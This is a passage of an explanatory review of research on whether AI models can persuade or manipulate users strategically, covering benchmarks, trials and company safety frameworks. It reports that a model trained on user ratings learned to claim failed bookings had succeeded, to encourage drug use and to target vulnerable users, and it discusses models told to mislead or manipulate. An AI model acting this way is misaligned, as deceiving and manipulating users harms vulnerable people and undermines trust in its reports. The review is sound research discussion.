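Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty, and nobody has lied. No investigation could lead to more convictions, because at least half of the convicted must be guilty and only 30 defendants are. If the investigation incriminated even one more innocent person, the chance of guilt would drop to 30 in 61, and the judge would acquit everyone.

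The general method is to calculate the persuader's expected success at each level of belief, then find the best way to split the listener's starting belief. Here the prosecutor splits the judge's 30% belief into 50% for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40. The average must still be 30%, because a rational judge can't expect evidence to raise or lower their belief on average.

Finding such a split takes calculation, so this is a kind of persuasion in which one would expect reasoning to help. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the theory as the basis for a test in which models argued about controversial claims. The target was a small Llama model that stated its position on a seven-point scale. These are the average shifts in the persuader's favour:

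| Persuader | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best, and its lead over GPT-4o grew from 0.17 points to 0.65 with three rounds. Cheng and You see this as a sign that stronger models adapt their arguments to earlier replies. They also found that larger models repeated themselves less as the conversation went on. But a persuader with three rounds can also say more, and R1 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides its reasoning.

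The test also doesn't closely match the theory. In the theory, the prosecutor has to commit to an investigation in advance, while someone arguing about a controversial claim can say whatever seems useful at the time. A plan that works on a perfectly rational judge might fail on a language model or a person.

How much reasoning seems to matter depends heavily on which model is being persuaded. Against Mistral 7B, another small model, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 points in one round, more than six times as much as against the original Llama target. A Llama model with only three billion parameters gained 1.21 against Mistral, and 1.45, almost as much as R1, after Cheng and You had trained it to persuade. Against the original Llama target, the trained model gained only 0.03 in one round and remained far behind R1 over three rounds.

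### Switching "thinking" on and off

Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but some models let users switch it on and off. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this feature in conversations between models. In the main test, after one model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, another tried to persuade it to choose a wrong answer.

When the persuader reasoned privately before writing its message, its success rate fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, but rose by 1.7 points for a small Hunyuan model. The declines may have occurred because a model thinking about the question notices reasons why the wrong answer is wrong and includes some of them in its argument. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that thinking introduced conflicting content.

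Showing the persuader's reasoning to the target raised the success rate by 21 points on average. To find out why, the researchers replaced the reasoning with other text:

| Text shown with the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
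| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the 21-point gain came from having more text, regardless of its content. Content still mattered when it conflicted with the argument, as another model's reasoning probably often did. But a page of random tokens would hardly persuade a person, so the gain is a poor guide to how reasoning would affect people.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, reasoning was more useful for resisting false arguments than for making them. When they ordered the models by score on a mathematics benchmark, low-scoring models were easier to persuade, but high-scoring models were not clearly better at persuading. Switching on the target's reasoning lowered the persuader's success rate by 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible.

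Better reasoning protects a model less against persuasion when there is no correct answer to check. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 changed its stated belief in up to 72.7% of cases when the persuasion relied on relevant facts. The models in Zhao and colleagues' study were also easier to persuade on matters of opinion.

### Can a good puzzle-solver persuade, or spot bad advice?

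In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems, persuade and resist persuasion in a single task, Sokoban, the box-pushing game from the formal planning tests. One model played while another gave advice. The adviser was told either to help the player or to make it fail. A planning program gave the adviser the correct solution, so the study could measure persuasion separately from the ability to solve the puzzle.

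The persuasion score is the share of cases in which advice changed the outcome in the adviser's favour, excluding puzzles where the player would have reached that outcome anyway. The vigilance score measures how well a player ignores bad advice and follows good advice. It ranges from −1 for a player that always does the opposite to 1 for a player that always judges the advice correctly.

| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Persuasion | Vigilance | Vigilance after a warning |
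|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 0.64 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 0.46 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Robinson and colleagues concluded that the three abilities are separable. The clearest example is Grok 4 Fast, which solved almost every puzzle alone but was the easiest player to mislead. A warning that the adviser might be malicious helped Gemini much more than it helped DeepSeek-R1.

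The evidence that solving and persuading are unrelated is weaker. The study's statistical test found no link, but the correlation across the five averages in the table is about 0.77. It drops close to zero without Claude Sonnet 4, which was worst at both. Claude's low persuasion score may also partly reflect unwillingness, since it sometimes gave useful hints when told to mislead. Grok was a good solver but an ordinary persuader, so the two abilities don't always go together. Five models are too few to tell whether they usually do.

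The tactics advisers used to mislead players suggest that planning had some use. GPT-5 consistently tried to steer the player into a position from which the puzzle could not be solved, which was the most effective tactic. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 more often recommended a detour that used up the player's moves.

A later version of the study moves Sokoban to an appendix and focuses on three more practical tasks: finding a safe download, choosing which code change to accept, and picking the best offer in an online shop. Six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded 71% of the time without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice. In Sokoban, malicious advice lowered success by 20 percentage points on average, though it did not hurt Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.8-27B.

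The revision keeps the finding that a capable model can be easy to mislead and extends it to more realistic work. It doesn't repeat the comparison of persuaders. Its detailed results compare the players, and its examples of advice all come from GPT-5. It also can't show whether better problem-solvers are harder to mislead, because the six models' success rates without advice were all between 67% and 74%.

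The new version helps explain why the models followed bad advice. When asked to estimate how good an action was, they rated the malicious adviser's choices far below the helpful adviser's, but they often didn't use this distinction when deciding what to do. A harness built around these estimates raised success under malicious advice by 36 points, twice as much as a simple warning did. It also made the models less likely to follow good advice, which lowered success with a helpful adviser by 17 points.

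### How far do reasoning scores predict persuasion?

The strongest hints that reasoning makes a model more persuasive come from experiments on simulated targets, but results with one simulated target may not hold for another, let alone for people. Moore and colleagues compared their human participants with language models playing the same role. A judge model rated how human the responses seemed on a 100-point scale. People scored 80, and an ordinary model playing a person scored about 65.

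The researchers also built a target that keeps a numerical record of related beliefs and updates it after each message. It scored 81, though the judge was a language model, which is a questionable judge of what seems human. In a result that doesn't depend on the judge, a deliberately naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated target in the intended direction but moved the new one slightly the other way. The choice of target also changed which frontier models ranked as the best persuaders.

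A benchmark with a simulated target may therefore give high scores for whatever that target happens to respond to, as with the random tokens. It can also underestimate how well a model persuades people. In MindGames, o3 did badly against a program that responded only to relevant facts, but persuaded people fairly well.

The trials suggest that a model's reasoning score is a weak guide to how well it persuades people. Among companies' own models in 2025, size had a small and unreliable effect, and a small model that chose its replies well could match a much larger one. A rough comparison over time also suggests this. The newer GPT-4o had an effect of about 12 points in the 2025 study, and the models in the 2026 trials averaged about 13, while scores on hard mathematics and planning rose far more over the same period. However, the two sets of trials used different issues, and the 2026 average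 still included GPT-4o.

None of these trials compared the same model with its reasoning switched on and off in conversations with people. The most useful experiment would do that while keeping message length the same. It would also need conversations in which the persuader has to find out what the other person cares about, because planning helps little when reciting facts works on almost everyone.

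## What would turn these abilities into strategic influence over users?

Most persuasion trials measure the effect of a single conversation. Strategic influence usually takes longer, because the persuader chooses today's message for its effect on what someone will believe or do later. A chatbot would be influencing a user strategically, rather than just pitching a savings account, if it asked about their money worries on Monday and explained inflation on Wednesday so that the account would look like the obvious answer on Friday.

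A good maths tutor does much the same. The tutor finds out what a pupil doesn't understand, teaches fractions now because the pupil will need them for algebra next month, and changes the plan after a bad test. So strategic influence isn't harmful in itself. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind article, distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits their emotional and cognitive weaknesses. The pupil also knows what the tutor is trying to achieve.

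A plan like either of these needs:

- an aim concerning the user
- a model of what the user knows and wants
- planning reliable enough to get through every step
- memory, and feedback on whether each step worked
- access to the user over days or weeks
- a user who doesn't notice the influence, or doesn't resist it

### When a plan beats a pitch

Suppose a direct pitch succeeds 10% of the time, and the alternative is a three-step plan in which each step has to work before the next can begin. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the plan succeeds 21.6% of the time (0.6³), more than twice as often as the pitch. At 40% per step, the plan succeeds 6.4% of the time, less often than the pitch. The two are equally likely to succeed at about 46% per step.

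A model could also make a pitch in each of the three conversations. If the pitches were independent, at least one would succeed 27.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate of even the better plan. The real figure would be lower, because people who have said no once will probably say no again, but simple persistence could still work about as well as planning.

Feedback changes the comparison more than anything else. A planner that notices when a step has failed, and can try it once more, does far better:

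| Success per step | Plan without retries | Plan with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4% | 26.2% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 59.3% |

### Where an aim could come from

The simplest way for a model to get an aim is for a person to give it one. A company can tell a model to promote its products, and a fraudster can tell one to win somebody's trust. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how Gemini 3 Pro handles such instructions, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were a public policy, a choice between two investment funds and a choice between two nutritional supplements. Two versions of the model had a hidden goal. One was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and the other was told not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards.

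In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions of the model changed more opinions than the cards did, but their results didn't detectably differ from each other, so the extra manipulation seems to have had little effect. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where one version did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics made the model duller, and that the health cards were unusually convincing. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure.

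These studies show that a model will pursue an aim someone gives it. But each participant had only one session, and the funds and supplements were invented, so the results can't show whether it could do so for weeks.

Training can also produce an aim that nobody intended. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards whatever earns a good rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed, or to make them doubt whether they wanted to travel. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted it to.

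In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. Filtering the worst conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

This experiment is good evidence that ratings can teach a model to treat vulnerable people differently, but weaker evidence about how often that would happen with real users. The vulnerable users came with descriptions hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which real people seldom supply. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model learned to please someone immediately. To teach it a long plan, training would probably have to reward results that arrive weeks later.

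Real user ratings contain a similar incentive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs about reality or hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of this received a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes favoured such answers too, although its developers had trained it to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones.

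A model might also form an aim itself. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) discusses the possibility that manipulating people helps a model achieve some other goal. A model told to raise a company's sales, for example, might find that anxious customers buy more. Diplodocus's apparent friendship with Zijlstra served its goal in this way, though only in a board game. Nobody seems to have documented a chatbot pursuing its own long-term aim involving an ordinary user. Such a case would be hard to recognise because models also imitate manipulative behaviour from novels and other training text, so a single manipulative message is poor evidence of a plan.

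### Knowing the user

In MindGames, o3 did much better when it could see people's preferences, but it rarely asked about them. Models may be somewhat better at judging how a conversation went. *Measuring Models' Manipulation* describes an experiment by Jocelyn Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, in which more than 1,000 people asked GPT-4o for personal advice. Some versions had instructions to serve someone else's interests. Four models then read the transcripts and estimated each person's belief after the conversation.

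The best model's estimates of how beliefs had changed correlated at 0.44 with the real changes, accounting for about 19% of the variation. Adding information about the person's personality, values and goals did not consistently help, much as personalisation added little in the political trials. The models also saw the whole conversation, whereas a planner has to predict reactions in advance, which is presumably harder.

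An assistant with access to someone's accounts may not need to ask questions to learn private details about them. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user wants a takeaway and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the assistant is supposed to mention the allergy and ask before passing it on to the restaurant. The same access could reveal debts, an illness or a failing marriage, and a model with a harmful aim could use that information without mentioning it.

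### Planning, memory and feedback

The best models can complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, but in those tasks the model can see program errors and retry. A user who isn't convinced may say "interesting" and change the subject. The model then doesn't know that the step has failed, so it can't benefit from retrying.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the long-term trials, in which some participants had a chatbot that could use their earlier conversations and others had one that could not. Over four weeks, participants rated the two equally engaging, likeable and helpful. These chatbots had no plan to carry out, though, and memory may matter more when a model has one, because it can hardly build on an earlier conversation that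 it cannot access.

There still seems to be no published test in which a model pursues a hidden aim concerning real people for several weeks. Ethics is one obstacle, since researchers can't harm volunteers. They could instead test the same abilities with a beneficial aim that participants have agreed to, such as learning a language.

### Access

Access is the condition that companies have most clearly met. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, and OpenAI put its total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If a single aim shaped all those users' conversations and changed the behaviour of one in 1,000, it would affect 1.2 million people. A fault in training could give every copy of a model the same tendency.

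Personal agents provide a different kind of access. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent. An agent can influence people without arguing, by choosing which hotels or news stories they see. GPT-5 created false beliefs in a similar way when it moved characters and objects between rooms.

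### What weeks of use do to people

Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

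Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants were about 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also relied on the warm versions slightly more, by 2.7 points on a measure that included acting on the chatbot's advice. The topic of conversation made a larger difference to reliance, which was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed personal and emotional matters than among those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people can come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, and they found no benefit to mental or social health. However, most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the study ending.

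Severe problems are rare in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common one, serious potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seemed to send them almost unchanged. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In these cases, the model became a persuasive adviser because people asked it to, and nothing suggests that it had planned this.

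Moderate and severe cases became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the people who give ratings may have changed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier research that found small links between time spent with chatbots, loneliness and emotional dependence. Cause and effect are unclear there too, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Dependence is also hard to measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' own reports of whether they depended on AI did not match the existing questionnaires.

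Repeated conversations may also help people do what they already want to do. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) studied a chatbot that coached people to be more active. Participants' reported step counts rose by an average of about 68 for each day since joining, but their confidence and intention to follow the advice did not change significantly. The trend doesn't show that the coaching caused the increase, since the keenest people may have stayed longest, but it is the kind of gradual change in behaviour that a well-meant plan would be designed to produce.

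### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics can point out that most of the measured effects are small and fade. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the median belief shifted by 3.3 points when GPT-4o was serving somebody else's interests. In the 2026 political trials, most of the AI's effect had disappeared within five to ten months.

Fading also limits the effect of repeated conversations. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift survives a month, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025. With one conversation a month, the total shift would rise from 10 points to 14 and then 15.6, but never pass 16.7. With one a week, the limit would be about 52 points. That figure is far too high because later conversations would surely achieve less than the first, but frequent contact does leave less time for effects to fade.

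Users also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots, so a plan that takes weeks has to work despite all of these other sources. People also push back during a conversation. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 was slightly less persuasive when it appealed to authority, and they found the same pattern in a separate set of 750 debates. In the Google DeepMind studies, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. People may be resisting crude pressure, but a model might also appeal to fear when it is already failing to persuade them.

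People resist much less reliably when they don't notice what is happening. Participants in the political trials were poor at spotting a persuader who made things up. Software that looks for manipulative language doesn't help much either, since its results were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

The doubts apply most to the average user. Belief shifts in that experiment had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a minority of people changed their beliefs a great deal. Competing sources also give less protection to people who talk to a chatbot every day and to hardly anyone else.

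### Company thresholds and European law

Of the three leading American developers, only Google has a specific threshold for manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies it to a model that, over the course of its interactions, can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could therefore cause severe harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, reasoning that this kind of harm develops slowly and that society can defend itself.

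Google labels the threshold "exploratory" and classifies the risk as misuse. That category fits cases where a fraudster sets the model's aim better than cases where the aim comes from training on approval. Google also decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. The newsletter frontierrisk criticises the limited outside accountability in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

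OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion and limited tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Influence that builds up over months isn't instantaneous, so it could qualify only if nobody could undo it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi found OpenAI's reasons for the change unconvincing. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links that rewrite to cybersecurity.

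OpenAI now deals with persuasion by restricting political campaigning, investigating influence operations and setting rules in its Model Spec. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI tells models to help people make their own decisions and warns against optimising for immediate approval, which is what went wrong in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The company has also published tests for emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

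Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but not for persuasion in general. According to the policy, a developer arguing that a misaligned model is safe in such a setting will probably need evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. This evidence concerns what a model does on its own, unlike Google's threshold, which covers what people could make it do.

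According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's binding AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Akbulut and colleagues would count attempts too, partly because testers can observe them before a model is released.

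A slow plan is difficult for both approaches. Every message in it might be true and friendly, and the harm might appear only months later. To recognise it, someone would have to examine the whole series of conversations and consider what the model left out.
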